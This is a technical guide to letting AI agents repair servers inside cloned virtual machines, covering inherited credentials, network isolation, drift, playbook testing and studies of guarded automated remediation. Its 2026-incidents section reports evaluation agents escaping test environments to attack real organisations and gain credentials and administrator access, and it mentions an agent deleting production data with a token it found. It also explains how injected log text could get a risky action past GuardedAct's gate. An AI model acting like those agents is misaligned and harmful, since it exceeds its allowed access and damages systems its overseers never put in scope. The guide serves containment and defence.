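The first command pauses writes through the QEMU guest agent, a helper program inside web-3, and then sends all new writes to a separate file. The original disk file no longer changes, so the second command can copy it safely. The third merges the new writes back into the original. The `--quiesce` option works only if web-3 runs the QEMU guest agent.

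deer.sh uses `virsh vol-download`, and its README calls the result a snapshot. On its own, however, this command just reads the disk from beginning to end. The README does not mention pausing writes or taking a snapshot first. The software may do so anyway, and an owner can find out by cloning a busy database server several times and running the database's own integrity check in each clone.

A copied disk also does not include the server's memory. If nginx on web-3 has stopped responding because of a fault that built up over weeks, the clone will start a fresh nginx that works. Daytona advertises copies of a running virtual machine that preserve its whole state. Such a copy could reproduce the fault, but it would also contain any passwords and customer data in memory at the time.

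Many organisations use Kafka to pass streams of records between programs. The deer.sh daemon can collect these records from production, remove personal data, and replay them to a Kafka-compatible server inside the clone, so that the agent can test a change against realistic traffic. According to the README, the agent "never sees raw production data", but this can apply only to the Kafka records. The clone's disk is a copy of web-3's, including whatever data and passwords web-3 stores. Removing those passwords beforehand is a paid feature.

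### The case for rebuilding instead

Several operations engineers on Hacker News thought Fluid solved the wrong problem. They keep their infrastructure as code, so they can build a test environment from files whenever they need one. One described giving an agent temporary cloud accounts, where it creates a complete environment and works on the files that define it. When the test ends, the engineer deletes the environment and keeps the improved files.

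Rebuilding a server from its configuration files has advantages over cloning it. The files have a history of who changed what, and the agent edits them directly, so nobody has to turn a manual repair into a playbook. A rebuilt server needn't contain customers' data or production passwords. Rebuilding also shows whether the organisation could replace the server after a disaster.

Another engineer pointed out that cloning one server isn't enough. A cloned application server needs a database other than the production one, so somebody may have to copy the whole system. By default, deer.sh cuts the clone off from production, which leaves the application without a database.

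aspectrr replied that language models write Terraform and Ansible files well but are "bad at guessing how production systems work". (Terraform is a tool for defining infrastructure in files.) An agent needs somewhere safe to run commands and see the results before it can write a correct file. aspectrr also had a particular kind of owner in mind, one with hundreds or thousands of virtual machines on its own hardware.

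Critics answered that tools can generate Terraform files from existing systems. Those tools mainly describe resources that a cloud provider manages, such as machines, networks and disks. They generally don't describe the packages and hand-edited files inside a server, which are the parts nobody has documented on an old on-premise server.

Rebuilding does not require a cloud. Red Hat has published instructions for using Ansible to create KVM virtual machines from a downloaded system image. Stapelberg (2026) runs coding agents in small virtual machines that he defines in files for NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds the whole system from its configuration. Only what he explicitly shares with the host persists, so he can discard a compromised machine and start again.

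Willison reports that Kurt Mackey of Fly.io, a cloud company, considers disposable sandboxes a poor fit for coding agents and prefers persistent machines with saved checkpoints, which Fly.io sells. A persistent machine may suit a developer who works on one project for months, but it is less suitable for server repair because a clone that is weeks old no longer matches production.

Neither side offered measurements, but the argument is easier to settle for a specific server. A rebuild reproduces faults in the configuration, while a clone also reproduces faults that built up on the disk. If web-3's playbook contains the wrong log rule, a rebuilt web-3 will have the same rule, but its log directory will be empty and its disk will have plenty of space.

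| Server | Better test environment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One of twenty identical web servers built from playbooks | Rebuild | The files are complete, and every repair belongs in them |
| An old server that people configured by hand | Clone | There is nothing to rebuild it from |
| A server with a full disk or a damaged package database | Clone | A new server would not have the fault |
| A large, busy database server | Rebuild with a restored backup | Copying the disk is slow and may damage the data |
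| A physical machine without a hypervisor | Rebuild, if files exist | The tool copies only virtual machines |

An owner should check that the files are complete before choosing to rebuild. The simplest way is to build a new virtual machine from them and see whether the application runs. If nobody has done this recently, someone has probably changed the live server without updating the files.

An agent can also examine a clone of an old server and write a playbook for rebuilding the whole machine. The administrator then uses the playbook to build a fresh virtual machine and compares it with the clone, starting with the installed packages, the running services and the files in `/etc`. Each difference is either something the playbook missed or a leftover that the owner can drop. This may take several rounds, but the owner has to do it only once per type of server, and later tests don't need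 a copy of production.

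## How can an agent harm production from inside a clone?

A clone can affect production through every live system it can reach and holds a credential for. A clone of a production server starts with that server's credentials, because they are on its disk. Unless someone changes the clone or cuts its network, an agent working only inside it can alter live data. Programs that start with the clone can do the same before the agent runs its first command. The clone also holds a second copy of customers' data, and it may compete with production for memory and disk.

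### Applying the test

For each live system that the original server works with, the owner checks whether the clone can reach it and whether the clone holds a password, key or other credential that the system would accept. If both are true, an agent in the clone can do whatever that credential permits. At PocketOS, the agent was working in staging, but it could reach Railway's API and had found a working token.

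Some databases accept any connection from the application server's address, so the address itself acts as the credential. Many internal services require no login at all, so any program that can connect to them can use them. A flaw in a service can also let a program in without a credential.

Cutting the clone's network access therefore protects more than removing secrets. One rule on the hypervisor host can cover every live system, including those the owner forgot, whereas removing secrets works only if someone finds them all. Most owners will still have to open a few connections for the application to work, and the two questions apply again to each one.

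### What a cloned application server inherits

Suppose app-2 runs an online shop, and some customers never receive their order confirmations. An administrator clones app-2 for an agent. The application needs a database, so the administrator attaches the clone to the ordinary server network, leaving its disk unchanged. Each of the following problems can then occur even if there is no attacker and the agent is careful.

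When the clone boots, the application starts, reads the database password from its configuration file and connects to the live database. The background program that processes new orders does the same, so two copies of it now take orders from the same queue. When the clone's copy takes an order, it reduces the stock in the live database but writes the invoice to the clone's disk, which the owner will later destroy. If the agent then runs the application's tests, the damage may be worse, because many test suites begin by emptying the database tables.

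**Scheduled jobs.** At 02:00 every night, app-2 charges customers whose subscriptions are due. The clone runs the same job at the same time, so some customers pay twice unless the payment system rejects duplicates. A clone started during the day may also charge customers, because Linux can run jobs that a machine missed while it was off. A systemd timer with `Persistent=true` runs a missed job as soon as the timer starts, so a clone made from Monday's copy and started on Thursday may run one in its first minute.

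app-2 sends its mail through a company relay that accepts messages from any machine on the server network, including the clone. If the agent tests its repair by placing orders under existing accounts, real customers receive confirmations for things they never bought. The copied disk may also contain queued messages, which both the original and the clone will then send.

An agent can damage other production servers if the clone contains working SSH keys. Each night, app-2 copies its invoices to a file server with `rsync --delete`, which removes any file from the destination that is missing from the source. While reproducing the fault in the clone, the agent clears the invoice directory. It later runs the copying script to check that it still works, and the script deletes the invoices on the file server. Without a working key in the clone, the script could not have deleted them. The key works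 from the clone because an SSH server normally accepts a key from any machine, unless the administrator has tied it to an address.

A clone can be mistaken on the network for the server it was copied from. If app-2 has a fixed IP address, its clone uses the same one. Other machines send traffic to whichever of the two they last recorded at that address, so some customers' requests reach the clone. Automatically assigned addresses can also collide, because some Linux systems request theirs with a machine ID stored on the disk, which the clone copies. The clone also has app-2's SSH host key, which clients use to recognise a server, so an administrator who means to connect to the clone but reaches app-2 gets no warning.

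### What the fixes cost

Every fix makes the clone less like the original, so some faults no longer appear in it. In this table, a stub is a small program that answers in place of a real service.

| Inherited from app-2 | Fix | Faults the clone may no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | A new password that works only on a test database | Slow queries and locks that arise with live traffic |
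| Scheduled jobs | Disable all of them and run the one under test by hand | Two jobs that fail only when they overlap |
| Mail relay | A stub that accepts each message and stores it in a file | Messages that the real relay refuses |
| SSH keys | Keys that only a test machine accepts | A full disk or wrong permissions on the real file server |
| Host identity | New name, addresses, machine ID and host keys | Licences, certificates and firewall rules tied to the old identity |

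Disabling scheduled jobs can also turn off a program the agent needs. On web-3, the program that removes old logs is a scheduled job, so an agent repairing the log rule has to run that program by hand to test its fix.

The owner should change the disk before the clone starts for the first time, since the jobs and the application start by themselves. A tool called virt-sysprep does part of this. Its manual, libguestfs' *virt-sysprep*, says that it can remove SSH host keys, stored network card addresses and user accounts. It also warns that running the tool on a live virtual machine can corrupt the disk, so the owner should run it only on the copy:

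```
virt-sysprep --list-operations
virt-sysprep -a app-2-copy.qcow2 --hostname app-2-clone \
  --operations ssh-hostkeys,net-hwaddr,machine-id,customize
```

The first command lists the available steps. An owner should choose which to run, because a step that removes accounts or clears files might also remove the fault. On Debian and Ubuntu, someone then has to generate new host keys before SSH will work in the clone.

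Another copy of the manual, *virt-sysprep(1)*, distinguishes the settings inside the disk from those in the hypervisor's description of the machine, which include its name, network card address and disk path. If the owner changes only the description, the clone's own configuration still has app-2's fixed IP address. Changing only the settings inside the disk can be worse, because the description still points to app-2's live disk.

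virt-sysprep is a general tool, so it can't identify the payment job or the database password. The people who run the application have to list those.

Some designs keep the real credential outside the sandbox. fluidbox's *Security model* describes one (fluidbox is unrelated to Fluid). The sandbox holds only a session token. When the agent calls its language model, a gateway checks the token, replaces it with the real credential and forwards the request. A component outside the sandbox fetches the source code before the agent starts. These are the vendor's claims, but the method is sound for preventing theft, because the agent never has the real credential to copy. It doesn't prevent misuse. If a similar gateway held app-2's database password, a command to delete all orders would still delete them unless the gateway refused it.

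Sandbox tools differ in the network access they allow by default. deer.sh gives its clones no route to production unless someone approves one. Shuru, another sandbox tool for agents, lets the owner tie each secret to named hosts and list the hosts that the sandbox may contact, but if the owner leaves out that list, the sandbox can contact every host. An owner should therefore test what a new tool does with an empty configuration.

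### A second copy of live data

Cloning can undo the limits on what the agent may read. On the live app-2, the mediator's account might be able to open only one log directory. In the clone the agent has root, so it can read every invoice, every stored password and the configuration file that the owner closed to the read-only account.

Security standards treat such a copy as live data. Control SA-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) requires an organisation to approve, document and control any use of live data in a preproduction environment, which includes development, test and integration environments. The organisation must also protect that environment at the same impact or classification level as the data. The impact level reflects how much harm a loss of the data or the system would cause. A clone of a high-impact server therefore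 needs high-impact protection, even if it exists for only half an hour.

An Australian control, *ISM-1420* on myctrl.tools, similarly lets an organisation use production data for testing only in an environment secured to the same level as production. In practice, the clone's host needs the same login restrictions, disk encryption and updates as the production host, so an old spare server will seldom qualify.

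NIST says that organisations can reduce the risk by using test or dummy data, and that a risk assessment can determine whether live data is acceptable. The Discourse team similarly advises building a duplicate site without sensitive data. However, a clone with invented customer details won't reproduce faults that depend on a particular real record, such as an import that fails on one surname with an apostrophe.

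A less drastic choice is to remove the data unrelated to the fault. The owner can do this by copying only the needed files to a new disk. Deleting the other files from the copied disk is not enough, because their contents usually stay there until something overwrites them, and root can read the raw disk. However, copying files to a new disk loses faults in the file system itself, such as the exhausted inodes in Red Hat's example.

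Destroying a clone may also leave most of its data behind. When several clones share a base disk, destroying one deletes only the changes made in that clone. A customer record that the company has deleted from production may still be in last month's base disk, and in any backup of the machine that stores that disk. Each base disk needs an expiry date, and its owner should exclude it from routine backups.

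NIST's control on testing changes before they reach production, CM-4(1), calls for separation in both directions. Tenable's *Separate Test Environments* gives an older wording, in which test activity must not affect operations and operational information must not inadvertently enter the test environment.

### The key that opens every virtual machine

The software that creates clones often has more power than any agent. Fluid's sample configuration logs in to the hypervisor hosts as root. Root on a KVM host can stop or delete any virtual machine there, and can read or change its disk. Restrictions inside the virtual machine, such as sudo rules and SELinux, don't apply to someone who edits its disk from the host. With five hosts of twenty virtual machines each, someone who obtains one key from the control node could damage all hundred machines, plus any snapshots stored on the same hosts.

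In deer.sh's June design, the clones run on the same machine as the daemon that holds such a key, so a program that escaped from a clone through a hypervisor flaw would reach that machine. Such flaws are rare, but they matter more when an agent has root inside the clone. If the clones have their own hardware, the key should stay on a third machine.

Replacing root with an ordinary account may not help much. On many Linux systems, members of the group `libvirt` can manage virtual machines without being root, but anyone with full control of libvirt can attach the host's disk to a virtual machine and edit the disk's contents. libvirt can restrict an account to certain machines and operations, though it doesn't do this by default. Proxmox can similarly limit the rights of an API token.

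An owner can also restrict the SSH key itself. This line in the host's list of accepted keys allows the control node's key to run one script and nothing else:

```
restrict,command="/usr/local/sbin/export-copy" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... control-node
```

The script would take a snapshot of a virtual machine from a fixed list and send the copy back. It may need root privileges, but someone who steals the key can only request more copies. Those copies still expose the data on the listed servers, so the list should be short.

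The most cautious arrangement is for the production host to take its own snapshots on a schedule and send them to the clone machine, which then needs no key for production. However, the agent can't request a fresh copy when a fault appears, and the latest one may be hours older than the fault.

### Memory and disk on a shared host

A clone with no network and no secrets can still harm production if both run on the same hardware. Suppose a host has 128 GB of memory and its production machines may use up to 100 GB. Three 8 GB clones fit in the rest, but a fourth brings the total to 132 GB. The fourth usually starts without an error, because KVM takes memory from the host only as the virtual machine uses it. The host runs short of memory later, perhaps when an agent loads a large database.

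When the host runs out of memory, the kernel usually kills a process that uses a lot of it, which is more likely to be a production database server than a small clone. Checking free memory when a clone is created can miss this problem, so the mediator should instead add up the maximum memory of every machine on the host. The administrator can also mark the clones' processes so that the kernel kills them first.

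Disk space can run out in the same delayed way. Administrators often allocate the virtual machines in a storage pool more space than its disks have, assuming that few will use it all. If a pool has 500 GB free and ten clones each rewrite 60 GB, the pool fills up, and writes from production machines in it fail or hang. Clones should have a separate pool of fixed size, so that only clones stop when it is full.

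To keep a clone from slowing production's disks, an administrator can cap the speed of the clone's disk, here at 50 MB per second:

```
virsh blkdeviotune app-2-clone vda --total-bytes-sec 50000000
```

A clone with a slower disk is a poor test of whether a repair made the application faster. If the owner can afford separate hardware, the clone can run realistic tests without slowing production.

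### Test environments that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in their test environments had acted on real systems outside them. All three were testing how well models could attack computers, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so the cases provide little evidence of how often a repair agent would do the same. They are relevant here because each organisation had either misjudged the boundary of its test environment or left a gap in it.

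Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had left internet access open. Anthropic believed there was none and had told the models so. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

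The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed the open connection until late July, when Anthropic searched its records. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed either. The search covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, about one run in 23,500. An owner who watches a few sessions and sees nothing unusual therefore learns very little about whether the boundary is secure.

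Anthropic wrote that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped. It said it would extend its continuous monitoring, improve its investigation tools and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also thought the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

Because the prompt said there was no internet, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one continued. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. Still, an administrator who tells an agent that it is in a clone and can't harm anything may likewise make an accident more likely if the clone has a route to production. A better instruction lists the systems that belong to the test and tells the agent to stop if any other system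 responds.

The OpenAI case involved a stricter boundary. OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages through an internal service. Its models still reached the internet, and from there the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The weak point was the package service, which had its own internet connection.

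OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes early signs of the incident. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the package service and resumed its tests, and by 8 July agents had internet access again. In the following days, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that day.

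OpenAI has since built network controls intended to stop a single compromised workload or supporting service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also adding more isolated sandboxes and investing in automated attacks that continuously test the boundaries. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a later test, OpenAI found that models compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, which is somewhat reassuring for owners who run a commercial agent with its safeguards on.

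The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own case in August. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its virtual machines isolated the agents from the rest of its systems, and that no agent tried to break out. AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a person outside refused a malicious code change.

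The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. Security monitoring revealed it by flagging unusual outgoing traffic, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It is now building finer network controls for these tests, and someone must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

An agent that repairs app-2 in a clone will often need to install software. If the clone's closed network allows access to a local package mirror, that mirror becomes part of the sandbox boundary. It should have no general internet access, hold no credentials for other systems and serve only the clones. An administrator can load packages onto it in advance, though an agent will sometimes need one that nobody foresaw.

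### Checking isolation from outside the clone

A test that an agent runs inside its own clone can't prove that the clone is isolated, because the agent has root there and can change the clone's firewall, tools and logs. A failed connection doesn't prove it either. If a request to the live database times out, it may still have arrived, and the network may have dropped only the reply. The owner needs to check the disk before the clone starts, the traffic at the hypervisor host, and the live systems.

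An administrator can open the copied disk without starting it and search for secrets and for the names of live systems. If app-2's database server is called db-1:

```
guestmount -a app-2-copy.qcow2 -i --ro /mnt/app-2
grep -rIlE 'PRIVATE KEY|password|db-1' /mnt/app-2/etc /mnt/app-2/srv /mnt/app-2/home
```

The search produces a list of files to examine. It misses compressed files and secrets stored inside a database, so an empty list doesn't prove that the disk contains no credentials.

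Next, the administrator starts the clone on a closed network and records what it sends. All its traffic passes through an interface on the hypervisor host, where the agent has no account:

```
virsh domiflist app-2-clone
tcpdump -ni vnet7 -w app-2-clone.pcap
```

The first command shows the interface's name, here `vnet7`, and the second saves every packet. A full-day recording with the scheduled jobs still enabled includes the nightly ones. The owner should apply the two questions to the system at each address the clone tried to contact. Monthly jobs won't show up, and a program that can't reach its first server may never try the second, so the administrator should also read the job list and the application's configuration.

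The third check is a deliberate attempt to get out. The administrator switches off the firewall inside the clone, since an agent could do so too, and tries to connect to each live system while a colleague looks for the clone's address in that system's logs or network traffic. The attempts should include some targets that people easily forget:

- The hypervisor host. On a standard closed network in libvirt, virtual machines can't reach the outside, but they can reach the host itself.
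- Other clones. If all clones share one network, an agent can change another agent's clone or log in to it. OpenAI's agents, most of which should have been working separately, exchanged messages through the package service.
- The name server. A server that forwards lookups to the internet can carry data out in the names it looks up.
- IPv6 addresses. A firewall rule written for IPv4 doesn't block them.

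Singh and colleagues propose the rule that a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. An owner who tested db-1 and the mail relay but not IPv6 can claim that the clone couldn't reach those two systems over IPv4, but not yet that it can't reach production. Singh and colleagues also advise recording the risk that remains despite the controls. For app-2's clone, that might be one line for the package mirror and one for the test database, each with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

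The boundary can change after a successful test, for example when someone adds a route, upgrades the hypervisor or reconfigures the clone software. OpenAI's July repair shows why the test has to follow every such change, including one meant to improve security. A small script can start a throwaway clone each night, repeat the connection attempts and send an alert if any live system records one.

Two more alarms are easy to add. The owner can put a false database password in each clone and have db-1 report any login attempt that uses it, because no legitimate program would. The hypervisor host can also count packets from the clone network to production addresses and turn the clone off when the count rises above zero. In libvirt the command is `virsh destroy app-2-clone`, which, despite its name, only cuts the power and keeps an ordinary clone's disk for someone to examine. The host should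 do this automatically, because a person may take half an hour to respond to an alert at night, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

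## Will a change that worked in the clone be safe in production?

A repair that works in a clone can still fail or cause damage in production. The live server may have changed since it was cloned, it handles real traffic and shares systems with other servers, and the playbook may lack a step that the agent did by hand. Running the playbook on a fresh clone reveals most missing steps, and comparing files just before the production run reveals recent changes. Problems that depend on load usually appear only in production, so the owner should prepare a way to undo the change and start with one server.

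### What differs between the clone and the live server

Drift is the set of differences that build up between a clone, the written configuration and the live server. Suppose the hypervisor copies web-3 at 02:00. At 09:00 an administrator adds a second website, with its own `rotate` line, to the end of nginx's log settings file on the live server. At 10:00 a colleague approves the agent's playbook, which replaces a line beginning with `rotate` so that the server keeps 30 old logs. When several lines match, Ansible's `lineinfile` module replaces only the last one. The playbook therefore changes the new website's rule and leaves the faulty one in place, and Ansible reports success.

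A clone also has no user traffic. Suppose the agent finds that the application on app-2 is slow because it has only 20 worker processes, and raises the number to 100. In the clone, the workers are idle and need little memory. Under load, each might need 60 MB, or 6 GB for all 100. If app-2 has 4 GB, it will run out of memory the first time traffic is heavy.

A change that works in the clone can fail in production because of other servers. Suppose ten application servers each open up to 40 connections to the database server db-1, which accepts 500. The agent tests raising each server's limit to 60 in a clone, where the test database has plenty of room. Once all ten production servers have the new setting, they could open up to 600 connections. The possible total first exceeds 500 when the sixth server is changed, bringing it to 520.

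The playbook can also be incomplete. In the clone, the agent may have deleted old logs to free space, corrected the log rule, and then written a playbook with only the correction. Ansible normally copies a small program to the server for each task, so this playbook may fail on web-3, where the disk is still full, before it changes anything. Other omissions take longer to notice. If the agent corrected the owner of an upload directory by hand and left that step out of the playbook, the production site will appear to work until a customer uploads a file.

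NIST's control CM-4(1) requires organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in production, looking for effects of flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility or intentional malice. Checking that the fault has gone covers only part of that list. Under a related control, CM-2(6), the test environment should mirror production as far as practicable so that the results are representative. Anything that depends on a password or scheduled job the owner removed from the clone therefore still needs to be tested another way.

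### How often playbooks from language models work

In *MicroRemed*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models write an Ansible playbook that repairs a fault. They ran three applications, each made up of many small services, and caused seven kinds of fault, including an overloaded processor, network delay and a wrong configuration setting. Each of nine models received a report with the name of the faulty service and the type of fault, and returned a playbook, which the test system ran without human review.

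The best model, Qwen3-Plus, repaired 30.29% of the faults when it wrote the playbook in a single pass and 38.94% when it could query the running system first and try again after a failure. The weakest models repaired about 9% in a single pass. In that mode the models almost never fixed configuration errors, which are common on ordinary servers.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In a clone, a playbook that doesn't repair the fault only wastes time. A playbook that repairs the fault but breaks something else is more worrying, and MicroRemed doesn't measure this. After each run, the test system checked only the fault it had caused, such as one service's high processor use, so a playbook that lowered that use by shutting down a neighbouring service would have counted as a success.

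### Testing the playbook on a fresh clone

The agent's own clone is a poor place to test its playbook, because the agent's manual changes are already there. The mediator should create a second clone from the same base disk and use it as follows:

1. Start the clone and confirm that it has the fault.
2. Run the playbook, then check with a program that the fault has gone.
3. Run the playbook again. Ansible's summary should now show `changed=0`.
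4. Reboot the clone and repeat the check.
5. Shut the clone down and compare its disk with the base disk and with the agent's clone.

The first step matters because starting a clone is itself a restart, which clears some faults. If the fault disappears when the clone boots, any playbook will seem to repair it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of cooperating agents that repair cloud services. In eight problems of one benchmark, the agents succeeded by restarting failing components one by one, because the artificial faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work against lasting causes such as a wrong configuration.

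Running the playbook twice reveals tasks that add something every time they run, such as a command that appends a line to a file. Rebooting reveals changes that existed only in memory.

For the last step, libguestfs, the project behind virt-sysprep, has a tool that lists the differences between two disks:

```
virt-diff --checksum -a web-3-copy.qcow2 -A replay.qcow2
virt-diff --checksum -a replay.qcow2 -A attempt-1.qcow2
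```

The first command lists everything that changed when the playbook ran, including files that a package's installation scripts created. The second compares that result with the clone in which the agent worked by hand. Each difference is either a missing step or a leftover from a failed attempt. Both lists will also contain log entries and temporary files, which the owner can filter out after seeing them a few times.

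Ansible can also predict a playbook's effect on the live server without applying it:

```
ansible-playbook repair.yml --limit web-3 --check --diff
```

In check mode, Ansible connects to web-3, works out which tasks would change something, and prints the old and new lines of each file. An administrator who ran this check at 10:00 would see that the playbook would edit the colleague's rule.

Check mode has several gaps:

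- Ansible normally skips tasks that run a shell command, so it predicts nothing for them. These are often the riskiest tasks.
- A task that depends on an earlier one may fail for no good reason. If the playbook installs a package and then starts its service, the service doesn't exist yet, because Ansible didn't install the package.
- Some modules don't support check mode, and Ansible skips them.
- A task with the line `check_mode: false` really runs.
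- The printed differences can include passwords from configuration files, so the mediator should not pass them to an outside model.

Check mode is therefore good at finding drift in files, while the fresh clone is better for finding missing steps.

### Applying the change

Drift can still occur between the check and the run, particularly if the approval waits overnight. The mediator can record a checksum of every file that the playbook will edit, and add a test to the start of the production run:

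```yaml
    - name: Read the checksum of the log rule
      ansible.builtin.stat:
        path: /etc/logrotate.d/nginx
        checksum_algorithm: sha256
      register: rule
    - name: Stop if somebody has changed the file
      ansible.builtin.assert:
        that: rule.stat.checksum == expected_checksum
```

The mediator supplies `expected_checksum` from the disk copy. If the test fails, the agent should start again from a new clone.

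*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a general form of this idea. Its software signs each approval together with a fingerprint of the evidence behind it, such as measurements and system state, and gives the approval an expiry time. A separate program holds the credentials and, just before acting, refuses the change if the approval has expired or the live system has moved too far from that evidence. He and Yu tested their own prototype on 2,500 requests, which shows that the method can run but not that it prevents accidents. They also acknowledge that an attacker who controls an authorised source could supply false evidence.

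If the change is meant for several servers, the owner should apply it to one of them first. By default, Ansible carries out each task on every server before it starts the next task, so a bad first task can hit a whole group at once. The `serial` setting changes this:

```yaml
- hosts: webservers
  serial: 1
  become: true
  tasks:
    # the repair tasks go here
    - name: Check that a page loads
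      ansible.builtin.uri:
        url: http://localhost/
```

Ansible now completes all the tasks on one server before starting the next, and it stops if the page doesn't load. But it moves on after seconds, and a memory shortage may take hours to develop, so it is safer to run the playbook on one server with `--limit`, wait, and then run it on the rest.

How long to wait depends on the change. A new log rule does nothing until the nightly job runs, so an hour without complaints doesn't show that it's safe. The change to the worker processes on app-2 needs to be watched through at least one busy period. Watching a single server wouldn't have caught the database connection problem, because five servers can take the new setting without exceeding the limit. Someone has to add up the connections that all the servers will open to db-1.

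An old server that nobody can rebuild usually has no identical copy where a change can be tested first. Its owner can apply the change at a quiet hour, with a person watching and the old files ready to restore. NIST's control CM-2(3) requires organisations to keep previous versions of the configuration so that they can roll back.

### Simulating the effect and scoring the risk

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system meant to decide automatically which repairs are safe enough to run without a person. A language model proposes repairs, a simulator estimates what each would do to other services, and a gate either runs the repair or sends it to a human.

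Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of fault in a social-network application that ran in 30 pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes manages. They repeated each fault 100 times, which made 500 trials, and compared four methods:

| Method | Faults repaired | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's repair runs at once | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules without a model | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
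| The model chooses from five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct, with simulation and a gate | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Harm fell by 20.4 points from the first method to the last. More than half of that drop, 11.4 points, came from restricting the model to five kinds of action: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting traffic, rate-limiting requests, and rolling back the configuration. This restriction needs no simulator or reviewer, and a server owner can copy it by giving the agent a few narrow repair tools.

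The remaining 9 points came from the simulation and the gate together, with 35% of the actions going to human reviewers. Cai and colleagues don't explain what the reviewers decided, and they don't seem to count the time reviewers took. Repairs took 8.8 seconds longer with GuardedAct than with the fixed vocabulary alone. The simulation accounts for about 8.2 of those seconds, and real reviewers would need far longer than the remaining 0.6.

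For each proposed action, the gate computes a score called rollback confidence, RC:

RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the action's blast radius, the estimated harm to other services, weighted by each service's traffic. B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident. r is a rating between 0 and 1 of how easily someone can reverse that kind of action. An action runs without review if its score is at least 0.6.

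A restart has r = 0.10. If a restart with B = 3 is the only proposal, B_max is also 3 and the score is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, so the restart goes to a person. If the model also proposes a much worse action with B = 10, the restart's score rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 and it runs unreviewed, even though it is as risky as before.

The formula lets us work out when each kind of action passes the gate:

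| Action | r | Runs without review if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest proposed |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 73% |
| Roll back configuration | 0.90 | any size |

A configuration rollback always passes, because its score can't fall below 0.90, even if the simulator predicts that it would harm every service. This is a serious gap when an attacker can influence the agent, because a rollback can restore an old setting that gave too many people access, and the simulator counts only slow responses and errors as harm. The model also writes the list of proposals, so text in a log could get a risky restart past the gate by leading the model to add one terrible option. Dividing by a fixed maximum, such as the worst blast radius in past incidents, would stop a proposal's score from depending on the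 other proposals.

The published results are also hard to reconcile. When Cai and colleagues lowered the threshold from the default 0.6 to 0.3, only 5% of actions went to people and the system repaired 94% of the faults. Removing the gate should give a similar result, but they report that it cut repairs by 14 to 20 points. They attribute this to risky actions that ran unchecked and caused further failures. The 5% of actions that the lower threshold still held back seem too few to explain a drop that large.

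GuardedAct's simulator is also cruder than a clone. It replaces each service with a small stand-in that replays the last five minutes of measurements, and it relies on a complete map of service dependencies, which old on-premise servers seldom have. Cai and colleagues tested only one small application and warn that a repair aimed at the wrong service may look safe in the simulator and run automatically. The most useful finding for an owner is that fixed actions cause less harm, because it doesn't depend on the simulator or the formula.

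### Undoing a repair that failed

STRATUS treats a repair as a transaction, which either succeeds as a whole or is undone. Before a repair, the system records the current state and computes a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines. It then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity has risen afterwards, an undo agent works backwards through a list of the changes and restores the earlier state. Only one agent may change the system at a time, because undoing one agent's work could otherwise destroy another's.

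Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |

Allowing more attempts hardly helped on its own, presumably because each failed repair left the system in worse condition for the next. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference between three and nine is large.

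The guarantee in STRATUS still allows an agent to make a live system temporarily worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a faulty program version, and the severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call the states in between "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but customers do experience them. An owner with a clone can let the agent make its failed attempts there, where they don't affect customers.

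Undoing works best when it restores both the machine and the agent's memory. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves the agent's conversation and working files before each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the software restores both. The agent also keeps a short note about what went wrong.

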